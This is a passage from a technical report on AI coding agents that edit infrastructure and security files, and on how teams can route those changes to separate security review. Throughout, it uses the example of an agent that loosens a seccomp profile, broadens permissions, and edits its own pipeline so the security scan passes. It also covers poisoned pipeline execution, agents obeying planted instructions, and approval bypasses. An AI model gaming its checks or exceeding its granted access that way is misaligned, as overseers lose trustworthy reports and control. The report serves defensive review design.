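The 24.1% for extensions is the highest figure. One explanation is that a new function or queue usually needs a permission before it can do anything, so adding one tends to broaden access whoever writes the change. Barrak and colleagues give no matching figure for people, so the 24.1% is not evidence that agents do worse than people, but it is a reason for teams to review extensions first.

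A type of change falls under "targeted review" if maintainers accept undisclosed agents' work about as often as human work, but at least 15% of agent pull requests broaden permissions, at least 15% may destroy stored data, or at least 5% introduce wasteful settings. Only extensions meet the threshold for permissions. New modules qualify because 39.4% of them introduced a wasteful setting, while migrations, refactorings and removals qualify mainly because they may destroy data.

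Barrak and colleagues place modifications and fixes under "delegate" even though more than one in ten of each broadened permissions, so the label is not a security judgement. The edits to the thumbnail service's manifest and IAM policy would count as modifications or fixes. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results and call the grouping exploratory. A team worried about access could reasonably set a threshold lower than 15%.

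Barrak and colleagues also paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period. They found that 10.4% of the agent pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones introduced at least one "smell", a pattern that suggests a problem. These smells concern waste, such as oversized servers, logs kept for too long and, most often, Terraform's record of the infrastructure being stored on a local disk. The near-identical rates are good evidence that agents and people are equally wasteful in this respect, but Barrak and colleagues did not make the same paired comparison for security.

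### Why the benchmark and the pull requests disagree

In Shaw's benchmark, the density of findings in model-written code was more than three times that in human-written code. On GitHub, the rate at which agents broadened permissions ranged from slightly below the human rate to about 1.4 times it. Both results can be right because the two studies examined different work and counted different things.

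Every file in the benchmark is new. Each protection missing from a new file counts as a finding, while changing one line of an existing file leaves its other protections in place. New modules, stacks and environments made up a minority of GitHub pull requests, at 21.4% of those by humans, 19.9% of those by undisclosed agents and 34.0% of those by disclosed agents. The human templates in the benchmark may also have gone through years of corrections, in which case Shaw compared a model's first draft with a person's finished work.

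*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) comes closer to measuring what happens when a model edits. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote Terraform files for the IaC-Eval requests, then repaired them for up to five rounds using errors from Checkov and Terraform's validator. In 13.8% of the 5,968 resulting sequences, a security check passed before a repair and failed after it.

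That figure is too high, because one check can apply to several resources. If a file has one encrypted bucket and one unencrypted bucket, the encryption check both passes and fails. The broad count then records a new failure after the next repair, even if neither bucket has changed. Agyekum and Santos also used a strict count, which requires the check to pass for every resource before the repair and fail for every resource after it. The strict count gave 3.3%, but it misses a repair that removes encryption from only one of two buckets. The true rate should lie between the two figures.

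The repairs differ from the thumbnail agent's edits. The models were working on their own files, with instructions to write secure code and a scanner that flagged insecure code, while the thumbnail agent was trying to get functional tests to pass. Most of the failures in the broad count followed a rewrite that added or removed whole resources, and only 3.6% came from deleting a security setting.

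*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models edit existing projects. It has 100 tasks from 34 real codebases that define AWS resources in ordinary programming languages. A model receives the whole codebase and an instruction, and its edit counts as correct if it passes unit tests. The best of twenty models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks. The tests check that the requested resources and permissions are present, so like most functional tests they can pass an edit that grants too much access. Running an access comparison on the same edits would also measure how often models weaken access controls.

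The amount of security detail in the prompt also matters. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked seven models for the same AWS resources at three levels of detail about security. When the request didn't mention security, 4 of 134 comparable files from Claude Opus 4 passed the Trivy scanner. That rose to 102 with general advice about encryption and public access, and to 124 with the exact rules listed. More detail did not always help. GPT-5.4 did worse with the full list than with the general advice, and the smaller open models hardly improved.

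A real repository often contains such guidance in its existing files, shared modules and written conventions, but it can also contain bad examples. In the paired comparison by Barrak and colleagues, both the agent and the person introduced a wasteful setting in 95 pairs, more than three times the number expected by chance. They conclude that these settings depend more on the project and the task than on who wrote the code. The same could be true of excess permissions, but that would need a separate test.

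Code in pull requests has also been filtered before submission, unlike benchmark files. In Shaw's benchmark, only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models were valid for the cloud service or tool meant to read them. An agent working in a repository would normally see such errors and correct them, and a developer who submits the agent's commits can change or discard them first. The traces that Barrak and colleagues looked for don't show how much of this happened. Other developers may catch further problems after submission, though Soualhi and Suleiman found that outside review of agents' mixed pull requests was far from universal.

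Finally, the number of scanner findings does not measure how freely a configuration grants access. A new bucket without access logs produces a finding but gives nobody access. The narrow permission for `thumbs/profiles/*` gives the service new access but should produce no finding, because nothing in it would break a general rule. Of the 38,803 findings in Shaw's benchmark, 2,849 clearly concerned identities and access and 4,554 concerned networks, while about 70% fitted none of the named categories. A model's configurations could therefore have three times the density of findings in human-written ones without granting access more freely, or grant access more freely without having more findings.

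### Existing seccomp profiles and container definitions

None of these studies measured how often agents weaken an existing seccomp profile or container definition. Shaw's benchmark includes 120 generated Kubernetes manifests, but all are new files. The five tools Barrak and colleagues chose do not cover Dockerfiles, seccomp profiles or plain Kubernetes manifests.

Their search also left a gap, because they looked for pull requests whose titles or descriptions name one of the five tools. The thumbnail pull request describes a profiling endpoint, so the search would miss it even if the team kept its IAM policy in Terraform. Reviewers are least likely to expect a permission change in mixed pull requests that are described as features, and these are probably underrepresented in the sample.

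Researchers could use the pairing method to compare agents and people directly. They would collect every pull request that changes a seccomp profile, manifest or Dockerfile, whatever its description, and match each agent's change with a person's from the same repository and period. For each change, they would check whether the new configuration permits anything the old one didn't and, if so, whether the feature needed it. The last step is the hardest because it requires knowing whether a narrower edit would have worked, as `PERFMON` might have for the thumbnail profiler. Researchers could also run a controlled version, giving agents and programmers the same repository and failing test, with a known narrow fix.

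Searching diffs for words such as `Unconfined` or `privileged` would be quicker, but it would miss every manifest where someone deleted the seccomp line.

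## What happens to mixed pull requests in review

An edit that weakens security, passes the tests and isn't caught by a text search still has to get past whoever merges the pull request. Soualhi and Suleiman provide the most direct evidence on how often anyone visibly checks agents' mixed pull requests. They studied 26,999 merged pull requests in two datasets, which gave conflicting results.

### How the study matched pull requests

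The larger dataset, AIDev, supplied 21,855 pull requests, all by agents. The smaller one, MOSAIC-3M, supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. All were opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August, and all came from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity.

The researchers classified each changed file by its path and name. A file under `.github/workflows/` counts as a pipeline file, a `Dockerfile` as a container file, and a Terraform file as a provisioning file (one that creates cloud resources). Classifying files this way requires no guesses about a change's purpose, but it can put security files in the wrong category. No rule covers seccomp profiles, and generic configuration files outside the application's folders count as maintenance. A pull request that changed application code and loosened a seccomp profile stored in its own file may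 therefore not have counted as mixed.

Mixed changes made up 4.48% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 4.55% in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30% of people's. In AIDev, 77% of the mixed changes touched pipeline files, 20% automation scripts, 19% container files and 10% provisioning, and some touched more than one kind. The results therefore apply more to pipeline edits than to edits of manifests or IAM policies.

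Mixed pull requests also tend to be larger, which could slow them down whatever they contain. To allow for this, the researchers paired them with application-only pull requests by the same agent. Both pull requests in a pair had to change a similar number of application files, in the same kind of code and the same family of programming languages, and either both or neither had to change tests. About a third of the mixed pull requests were too large to have a close match, which left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. In much the same way, the researchers paired 79 of the mixed pull requests written by people.

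### Slower in one dataset, less reviewed in the other

In AIDev, the application-only changes took a median of 3.47 hours to merge and their mixed partners took 16.60 hours. In a model that also adjusts for lines changed and the repository's popularity, mixed changes take an estimated 3.24 times as long. But the median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours (about 50 minutes), so many mixed changes were only a little slower than their partners, while some took far longer.

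Pipeline edits multiplied merge time by 3.83 and provisioning edits by 2.73. Container edits, such as changes to a Dockerfile, had no clear effect. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay for mixed changes.

The datasets also differ on review. The table gives the share of pull requests that received a formal review from someone other than the author, and the share that merged "silently", without a review or comment from anyone else. The rest received comments only.

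| Authors and dataset | Pairs | Reviewed, application-only | Reviewed, mixed | Silent, application-only | Silent, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The fall in MOSAIC-3M amounts to only 13 pull requests, from 42 reviewed to 29. The paper's p-value of 0.052 is for the rise in silent merges, from 34 to 45. If infrastructure files made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. This is weak evidence that maintainers check agents' mixed changes less than agents' other changes. The gap between agents and people is wider than either shift, though the researchers didn't match agents' changes with people's.

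The different mix of agents in each dataset may explain part of the disagreement. Copilot and Codex wrote three quarters of the mixed changes in AIDev. Claude Code is almost absent from AIDev's mixed changes because GitHub's interface had supplied no file lists for 94.5% of its pull requests, but it wrote nearly half of the agents' mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M. A programmer who assigns a task to Copilot usually first sees the result as a pull request, so any questions appear there. Someone who runs Claude Code on their own machine can read the diff before opening the pull request, and that review leaves no trace on GitHub.

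### What a silent merge means

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' matched mixed changes merged silently. The median time for these changes was 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. For mixed changes that people reviewed, it was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

Someone may still have read a silently merged change carefully before merging it. Half an hour is enough to read a small diff, though probably not to find out whether a profiler needs `SYS_ADMIN`. Silent merging is also common among agents' pull requests in general, accounting for 79% of those in AIDev, most of them by Codex, and 49% of those in MOSAIC-3M.

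The paper's abstract also reports that agent authorship reduces the odds of human review by 63.7%. That figure covers every kind of change and comes from 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M by outside contributors, who cannot write to the repository themselves. A reader could easily take it to describe only mixed changes, because the abstract's next sentence gives the share of mixed changes that merged silently.

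In that group, 82.7% of people's pull requests and 63.6% of agents' received a review from someone else. The odds of review were about 4.8 to 1 for people and 1.7 to 1 for agents, or roughly 63% lower for agents before any adjustment. An agent's pull request was 23% less likely to receive a review, which is still a substantial difference. It doesn't come from maintainers merging their own agents' work, because these contributors lack write access.

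### How far the results are causal

The phrase "A Causal Study" in the paper's title is too strong, because the researchers observed existing pull requests and could not assign infrastructure edits at random. Matching adjusts for recorded differences, such as size and language, but not for the reason for a change. A feature that needs a new pipeline step may be harder to judge than one that doesn't, and it might take just as long to merge even if its author submitted the pipeline edit separately. Soualhi and Suleiman acknowledge that they couldn't observe developers' intentions or private conversations.

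The comparison of outside contributors has a similar weakness. It adjusts for size, tests and the repository's popularity, but the paper lists no adjustment for the individual repository. If people send agent-written changes mainly to projects that review little, part of the apparent effect of authorship is due to the project.

The sample also contains only merged changes. It leaves out any dangerous edit that a reviewer caught and rejected, so review may work better than the figures suggest. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) gives an idea of how many changes are missing. It found that 67.8% of the 2,383 agent pull requests that edited pipeline files were merged, compared with 71.8% of agent pull requests that didn't edit them.

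Ghaleb suggests the lower rate may reflect slightly closer scrutiny, but the pattern differs between agents. Copilot's pull requests merged more often when they included a pipeline edit (58.7%, against 40.9% without one), and so did Devin's. Codex's merged less often with one (77.0%, against 82.9%). Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests in the dataset, so its high merge rate raises the average for changes without pipeline edits. The overall gap is therefore poor evidence that maintainers hold pipeline edits to a higher standard.

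Both studies cover agents from 2025 and well-known open-source projects. Agents now submit far more infrastructure changes, and a company with its own infrastructure team may review those changes differently.

### A change that edits its own check

In both datasets, most of the mixed changes edited the pipeline, which also contains the project's automated checks. With GitHub's usual trigger for pull requests, the run uses the pull request's version of the pipeline file. The thumbnail agent's edit therefore takes effect before anyone approves it, and the run passes even though the scanner reports `Unconfined`.

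This makes the verification circular. A check provides evidence only if its result depends on what it examines. Suppose a scan fails 80% of changes that contain a serious weakness and 10% of harmless ones. A pass then multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. After the thumbnail agent's edit, both kinds of change always pass, so the multiplier is 1 and a pass gives no information about what the scan found.

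Soualhi and Suleiman apply this conclusion too broadly, to any pull request that edits its own workflow. If an agent only adds a job that publishes documentation, the scan can still fail, so its result is as informative as before. Someone has to read the pipeline diff to tell whether an edit affects the scan.

A misleading pass matters because it can affect whether maintainers merge a pull request. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) cites earlier research in which pull requests with passing builds were more likely to be merged. Once someone merges the thumbnail edit, the scan also can't block any later change, including changes by programmers who don't know about the edit.

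The same problem affects Ghaleb's evidence on reliability. Pipeline runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for agent pull requests that edited GitHub's workflow files and 74.9% for those that didn't. Ghaleb concludes from this that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. But an agent can raise the success rate either by repairing a pipeline or by stopping one of its steps from failing the run, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

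A pipeline edit can also cause harm before anyone merges it. In poisoned pipeline execution, an attacker proposes a change to the pipeline file, or to a script or test that the pipeline runs. The pipeline executes the attacker's commands while checking the change, using whatever credentials it holds, so the attack works even if no one approves the change. The theft of AWS's token through CodeBuild worked this way.

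GitHub withholds stored secrets from ordinary workflow runs on pull requests from an outsider's fork, which reduces the risk from strangers. Runs on a branch in the repository itself, where a team's agent often works, normally have access to those secrets. An agent that followed planted instructions could therefore run an attacker's commands with more access than the attacker could get directly.

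The thumbnail edit involves no attacker or theft, but it shares a cause with poisoned pipeline execution, because in both cases the author of a change controls the process meant to check it. A check that the pull request could not edit would still have failed the pull request over `Unconfined`, but protecting the pipeline's credentials requires limiting what unapproved code can access when it runs.

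### Scrutiny of changes labelled as security work

Maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often, and take longer to close them, when the stated purpose is security. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions of 33,596 agent pull requests for security terms, then confirmed by hand that 1,293 were security-related. Among closed pull requests, maintainers had merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The security-related ones took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with 0.11 hours for the others, and drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

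Much of the gap in merge rates reflects size. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by description length. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, security-related changes merged about as often as others. A clear gap remained only in the group with the longest descriptions, which contained three quarters of the security-related changes. In that group, 53.4% of security-related changes merged, against 60.2% of others, and they took a median of 16.5 hours to close, against 5.7. Description length is a crude measure of complexity, so the remaining differences may not all come from closer scrutiny.

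Security-related changes to configuration and compliance files closed much faster than other security work, with a median of 0.86 hours compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. The mean for configuration was 127 hours, so a few changes stayed open for a very long time.

The thumbnail pull request would not have qualified for this sample because its stated purpose was profiling, not reducing a security risk. The study shows that maintainers look harder at changes presented as security improvements, but it provides no evidence that they look equally hard at a feature that also loosens a security file.

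Review doesn't reliably stop flawed changes, even when a pull request has a security label. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 pull requests from the same source. They ran Semgrep, which scans code for weaknesses, on each repository with and without the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new finding.

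In the per-agent figures from Rabbi and colleagues, new Semgrep findings appeared in 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) and in 29 of the 219 that maintainers closed without merging (13.2%). Pull requests with new findings merged about as often as those without. Some findings are probably false alarms, and maintainers often reject pull requests for unrelated reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. But if reviewers were consistently catching the problems that Semgrep detects, the share with new findings should be clearly lower among merged pull requests.

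### A few lines in a large diff

The thumbnail agent's security edits are a few lines spread across four of fourteen files. Four lines would be less than 2% of the median agent-written infrastructure pull request in the sample Barrak and colleagues collected.

Research on code review suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each file as a pull request includes more files. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) estimates that each additional file lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If this rate applied to the thumbnail change, adding the ten feature files to the four security files would reduce each security file's odds of a comment by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Reviewers can also comment on a file and still miss its defect. The same study found that files near the top of a pull request attract more comments, yet over 57% of those files later needed a bug fix.

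*First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment on whether a file's position in a review affects whether reviewers find its defects. Participants reviewed a change with defects planted in two files, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two came first and which came last. One defect was a mishandled corner case, which 34 participants found when its file came first and 18 found when its file came last.

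Review tools often list files alphabetically, and *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes earlier studies in which files near the start of the list received more comments. One study found this effect even after allowing for the number of added lines. In an alphabetical list, a pipeline file under `.github` would appear near the top, while an IAM policy in a `terraform` folder would come near the end, after most of the endpoint's code.

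GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that passing tests and clean code make agents' work easy to approve. The warning is advice rather than a measured result, but the thumbnail pull request fits the description.

Excess permissions may also be harder to recognise than the defects in these experiments. A reviewer can find a mishandled corner case by reading the code closely. The line `"Action": "s3:*"` is valid, and the reviewer can see that it is too broad only by knowing which storage actions the service performs. To judge a deleted seccomp line, the reviewer has to know the cluster's default, which may not be in the repository. The person best qualified to review the profiling endpoint may know neither, which is one reason to send security files to a different reviewer.

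## Building a separate review path for security files

Suppose the thumbnail company has a small platform security team that knows which system calls the cluster blocks and which storage actions the service performs. Nothing yet sends the agent's manifest to that team. To set up a review path, the company has to detect when a pull request touches a security file, ask the team to review it, and block the merge until the team has done so. It also has to ensure that the approver is neither the author nor the person who instructed the agent, and record the decision. GitHub and GitLab have settings for most of this, but an administrator has to turn several of them on.

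### An ownership file for the thumbnail service

Both platforms detect security files by path. A file named `CODEOWNERS` pairs path patterns with code owners, the people or teams responsible for those paths. On GitHub, the thumbnail repository's version could look like this:

```
*              @acme/thumbnails

/Dockerfile    @acme/platform-security
/k8s/          @acme/platform-security
/terraform/    @acme/platform-security
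/.github/      @acme/platform-security
```

If several patterns match a file, the last one determines its owner, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. The manifest in `/k8s/` matches both the `*` rule and the later `/k8s/` rule, so the security team owns it. Moving the `*` line to the bottom would give the feature team every file and the security team none, even though the five rules would be the same. Adding `*.yaml @acme/thumbnails` at the end would take only the YAML files, including the manifest, from the security team.

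Mistakes in this file are easy to miss. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns nobody if a team doesn't exist or lacks write access to the repository. If a pattern has no owner after it, GitHub exempts the matching files from code owner review. Paths are case-sensitive, so a rule for `/K8s/` protects nothing here. GitHub highlights syntax errors when someone views the file, but it doesn't highlight a misspelled folder, because that is valid syntax. A team can test the file by opening a pull request that changes one line in each security file and checking whom GitHub asks to review it.

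GitHub reads the ownership file from the pull request's base branch, so an agent can't remove its own reviewer in the same change. It could still do so with two pull requests, one that deletes the `/k8s/` line and a later one that sets the seccomp profile to `Unconfined`. The ownership file therefore needs an owner too. In the example, the file is in `.github`, so the last rule covers it, as GitHub recommends.

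GitLab lets a team divide its ownership file into sections. According to GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file*, the last matching rule applies within each section, and GitLab enforces every section separately. A manifest can therefore need approval from both the feature team and the security team, whereas GitHub would require only the security team's. A team can also require several approvals for a section, or make the section optional by putting a caret before its name.

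In GitLab's CODEOWNERS format, an exclamation mark exempts a path from approval, and a later rule in the same section can't undo the exemption. GitLab's sample exempts files that "automation" updates, including `.gitlab-ci.yml`, so copying it removes owner approval from the pipeline file that runs the project's scans. According to GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, GitLab also automatically approves a rule in merge requests if none of its owners is accessible. This can happen when the only person named in the rule leaves, so naming a team is safer.

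### Blocking the merge

By default, an ownership file on GitHub only requests reviews. An administrator can make them mandatory by turning on "Require review from Code Owners" in the branch protection settings. Each changed file then needs approval from one of its owners, so the thumbnail pull request needs approval from both teams. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* recommends requiring a pull request for every change to a protected branch, requiring checks to pass, and blocking both direct pushes and force pushes, which can rewrite the branch's history. Without the ban on direct pushes, an agent with write access could skip the pull request.

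These settings also make a tool that merges pull requests as soon as their tests pass wait for the required approval. An administrator should also have GitHub dismiss approvals when new commits arrive. Otherwise, an agent could add `SYS_ADMIN` after the security team has approved `PERFMON`.

A company with many repositories can set the requirement centrally. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for changes to files matching chosen patterns, across an organisation or enterprise. One of GitHub's examples requires two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. Administrators manage the rule in GitHub's settings as part of a ruleset, a group of branch rules, so a pull request can't edit it. GitHub presents the rule as an addition to ownership files, which can also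 name individuals and request optional reviews.

Exemptions can let an agent bypass these protections. In November 2025, GitHub began letting administrators exempt its own agent from selected rulesets (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). It did so because the agent couldn't sign its commits and was disabled wherever a ruleset required signatures. GitHub's documentation now says Copilot can sign commits, so an exemption granted for that reason is worth removing. GitLab lets designated service accounts and access tokens bypass approval policies (*Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*). The feature is meant for routine automation, but an agent would also avoid review if it ran under such an account or found such a token, the way the PocketOS agent found its token.

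### Who may approve an agent's change

When a programmer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one person has considered the change, not two, as when a colleague approves the programmer's own work. Both platforms try to prevent this for the agents they run themselves.

On GitHub, Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who asked for the change can't approve it either. If the repository requires approvals, another reviewer must approve the pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. When an automation starts the agent on a schedule or after an event, the same restriction applies to whoever created the automation. The security team therefore needs at least two members, so that one can approve changes the other requested.

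GitLab's agents act through a service account, but GitLab records the human user as the merge request's author. GitLab's *Composite Identity* explains that if the service account were the author, the person behind it could approve the change, because GitLab's rule against self-approval checks only the author. That rule is on by default, but an author can override it in a single merge request unless an administrator prevents overrides, according to GitLab's *Edit merge request approval settings*. Another setting, described in GitLab's *Merge request approvals*, prevents anyone who added commits from approving the merge request, including a reviewer who contributed a fix to a colleague's change.

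Neither platform can always identify who instructed other agents. If a programmer runs an agent locally and opens the pull request from their own account, the usual ban on self-approval applies. But if the agent has its own bot account, GitHub lists the bot as the author and counts the programmer as an independent reviewer. The team then has to record who instructed the agent and not count that person's approval.

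Copilot opens its pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready. GitHub doesn't automatically ask code owners to review drafts, so the security team may not learn of an agent's edit until a person marks the draft as ready. By default, the pipeline also doesn't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access approves it, which keeps unreviewed code away from the pipeline's credentials. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The agent then gets its test results sooner, but an edit to a pipeline file can take effect before anyone has read it.

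The approver may also be an AI system. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's review count towards the required number of approvals. The setting is off by default, and repository administrators can choose which paths Copilot may approve. A team could reasonably let it approve documentation but exclude the four paths in the thumbnail ownership file. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends that an agent never review its own code, and warns that two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. Using a different model for review reduces that risk, but AWS still leaves the merge decision to a person.

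### Recording the decision

GitHub automatically lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the person who gave it the task as the co-author, and each commit message links to the log of the agent's session. The audit log marks events caused by an agent and gives them a session number, so an investigator can trace a permission to the session that added it.

These records show who acted, but they may not show why the approver accepted the permission. They can also be hard to keep. GitHub advises companies to send audit events to their own system, and notes that nobody can export the session transcripts, which contain the agent's reasoning. The overview for enterprise administrators shows sessions from only the last 28 days.

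The approver should therefore write the reason in the pull request. For the storage permission, two sentences are enough: "The profiling endpoint saves its results to `thumbs/profiles/`, so the service may write there but not read. Remove this permission if we remove the endpoint." Copying the note into the policy's Terraform file, or into a text file beside it, helps because the next agent to edit the policy is likely to read it there.

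### One pull request or two

The team could ask the agent to propose its infrastructure edits separately from the endpoint. The security team would then review four files instead of fourteen, with no feature code to distract it. It could also refuse `SYS_ADMIN` earlier, so the agent could look for a narrower setting before building the whole feature around it.

The separate change is harder to judge, however, because its diff doesn't contain the code that needs the permission. The reviewer has to rely on the agent's description instead of checking that the endpoint only writes profiles and so needs only `s3:PutObject`. The permission also has to merge first, since the endpoint's tests fail without it. If the team then abandons the endpoint, the unused permission remains, and if the team reverts the endpoint later, someone has to remember to revert the permission too.

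Keeping the change in one pull request and adding a second approver avoids these problems. The ownership file already does this by having the feature team approve the endpoint and the security team approve the security files. Reverting the pull request removes the feature and its permissions together. But the security reviewer again faces a long diff, and the feature waits for the slower of the two teams.

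The agent can put the security edits in their own commit, so that the reviewer can read them separately and still compare them with the rest of the pull request. Stacked pull requests, which GitHub describes as an ordered series of small changes, let someone reviewing the permission open the next change to see how the endpoint uses it. The team should then merge the two changes close together so that no unused permission remains.

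For the thumbnail service, one pull request with two approvals seems better, because the storage permission makes sense only with the endpoint. Splitting the change into two pull requests works well when the infrastructure is useful on its own, such as a new deployment role for several services, or when the security diff is too long to read alongside the feature.

### Files that a path list misses

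An ownership file protects only the paths it lists. A pipeline file may contain a single command, such as `terraform apply`, while the files it reads define the permissions it creates. If the ownership file lists the pipeline file but not those files, an agent can expand a role's permissions without alerting the owner.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often commits in 20 public repositories changed the files behind an approved file without changing the approved file itself. For each repository, he chose a file that a person might approve, usually a workflow, and identified the other files its run reads. He then examined up to 500 commits per repository, 5,251 in total. Of the 542 commits that changed a file the run reads, 296 (54.6%, with a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%) left the approved file untouched. Where the files behind the approved one set cloud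 roles, workflow permissions or cluster access, 56 of 102 commits left it untouched.

These were ordinary edits with no attacker involved, and Hossen didn't assess how many of them widened access. The interval is wide because the edits were concentrated in a few repositories. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 edits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen found the repositories by searching for files that hand work to other files, so the percentage doesn't describe repositories in general.

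The 54.6% applies to a rule that watches only the approved file, so it doesn't mean that every path list misses half of the relevant changes. The thumbnail ownership file covers the whole `/terraform/` folder, including any modules inside it. It would still miss files elsewhere, such as a script in `/tools/` that the pipeline runs to start the scanner. Making that script always report success would have the same effect as `continue-on-error: true`, without touching `.github`.

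### Approving a file, a set of files or a commit

The same problem affects approvals that outlast a single review, such as permission for an agent to run a deployment command whenever it needs to. Hossen uses the term "authority set", written A(R, t), for the files that a run is configured to read, given a repository state R and a task t. The set contains the approved file and every repository file it references, directly or indirectly.

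An approval can record a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file's content changes. Before the run, a program recomputes the digest and stops if it differs. A single-file approval covers only the file the approver saw. A file-set approval covers a set of files S. It is sound if S contains all of A(R, t), and exact if S equals A(R, t), so that unrelated edits don't invalidate it. A whole-commit approval covers every file in one saved version of the repository. It is always sound, but the next commit invalidates it.

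| What the approval covers | Commits that require a new approval, of 5,251 | Relevant commits missed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| Exact file set | 542 | 0 |
| Whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

A file-set approval therefore has to be renewed on about one commit in ten. The rate varied from 20 in 1,034 commits for policy programs to 131 in 277 for workflow steps that call other steps. For a single deployment, approving a commit and running exactly that commit is simpler and needs no list of files. File sets are for permissions that should stay valid while unrelated work continues.

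In one of Hossen's demonstrations, the approved file was a policy program that decides how many people must approve a high-risk change, but the number was in a configuration file beside it. Changing `min_human_approvals` from 1 to 0 left the program untouched, so a check of the program alone accepted the edit, while a check of both files rejected it. Another edit, outside an approved workflow, gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket. Hossen made both edits on local copies of public repositories. The policy case matters when building a review path because the settings that require approval are themselves security files.

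### Whether agents can name the files themselves

In June 2026, Hossen tested whether an agent that has just read a repository can list the files behind a deployment. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent ran all four cases eight times and had to produce a digest over the files it considered relevant. Two runs didn't count because the agent had read an earlier answer list.

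Of the remaining 62 records, 59 covered every file in the audited set, and 24 matched it exactly. Most of the others included extra files, which requires more approvals but leaves out nothing in the set. In one case, both agents always covered the full folder of a package for Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes. Helm reads that folder, and counting it as the right answer raises the number of exact matches to 40.

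In the Terraform case, 16 runs produced five different sets of files. Codex found all 43 files every time, but two of Claude Code's eight records left out all 42 Terraform files and covered only workflows. Their digests were correct, so nothing in the records showed that files were missing. An approval based on either record would have allowed any change to the deployed permissions.

Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't help either. They said one file was not enough in 44 of 48 runs where the task depended on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs where it depended on only one. Newer models may do better, but a wrong list would still look correct. Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the digest itself and treat the agent's list as a proposal. The program can take the real list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs, a human-reviewed list, or a rule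 that covers whole folders.

Folder rules are the easiest to add to an ownership file, but they need exceptions. In two of the three multi-file cases, one relevant file was outside the main folders. Identifying the relevant files is difficult for people too. In his audit, Hossen changed 12 of 30 draft sets and rejected another 10 cases, most of them because he couldn't complete the set. A team can start from each pipeline file, follow every script and folder it refers to, and add those paths. To catch changes to files the list still misses, the team has to compare what the old and new configurations permit.

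The list should also include the files that instruct agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, and those that connect agents to outside tools. GitHub advises protecting them with code owners, because one edit can change how agents behave in many later sessions.

### Stricter treatment or the same path

People who run these systems disagree about whether a change should face extra scrutiny because an agent wrote it. GitHub's guidance for large companies calls for the same checks, scans and review gates for agents as for people. *AI Coding Assistants and Infrastructure as Code* (Moustakis, 2026) also puts agents' infrastructure changes through the same pull request process as human-written code. Its sample instructions for Claude Code require human approval for IAM, network and production changes, but that requirement depends on what the change affects.

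The GitLab feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes the stricter view, held by a customer that wants two human approvals when an AI service account wrote any of the commits and one when people wrote them all. AWS takes a middle position, matching the depth of review to the risk of the change and adding a second reviewer for anything security-sensitive.

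Whether agents' changes need stricter review depends partly on whether they are riskier than people's. Shaw's benchmark supports stricter review of new files, but Barrak and colleagues did not establish that agents broaden permissions more often than people do in real pull requests. Speed is a better argument for caution, since an agent can repeat the same mistake in dozens of repositories before anyone notices it.

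Requiring an extra approval for agents' changes also depends on whether the platform can identify them. In the sample by Barrak and colleagues, about 72% of the pull requests with signs of an agent didn't disclose it through the account or description. A rule that relied on disclosure would have missed them. A rule that searched commits for traces would catch more, but it would give a programmer in a hurry a reason to delete the line "Generated with Claude Code", and the team could end up knowing less about what its agents do.

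The two positions are closer than they seem, because equal treatment already requires one special rule for agents. For two people to judge an agent's change, a team has to ignore the approval of the person who requested it, as GitHub does. On GitLab, the requester counts as the author and can't approve, so the customer's proposal would involve three people.

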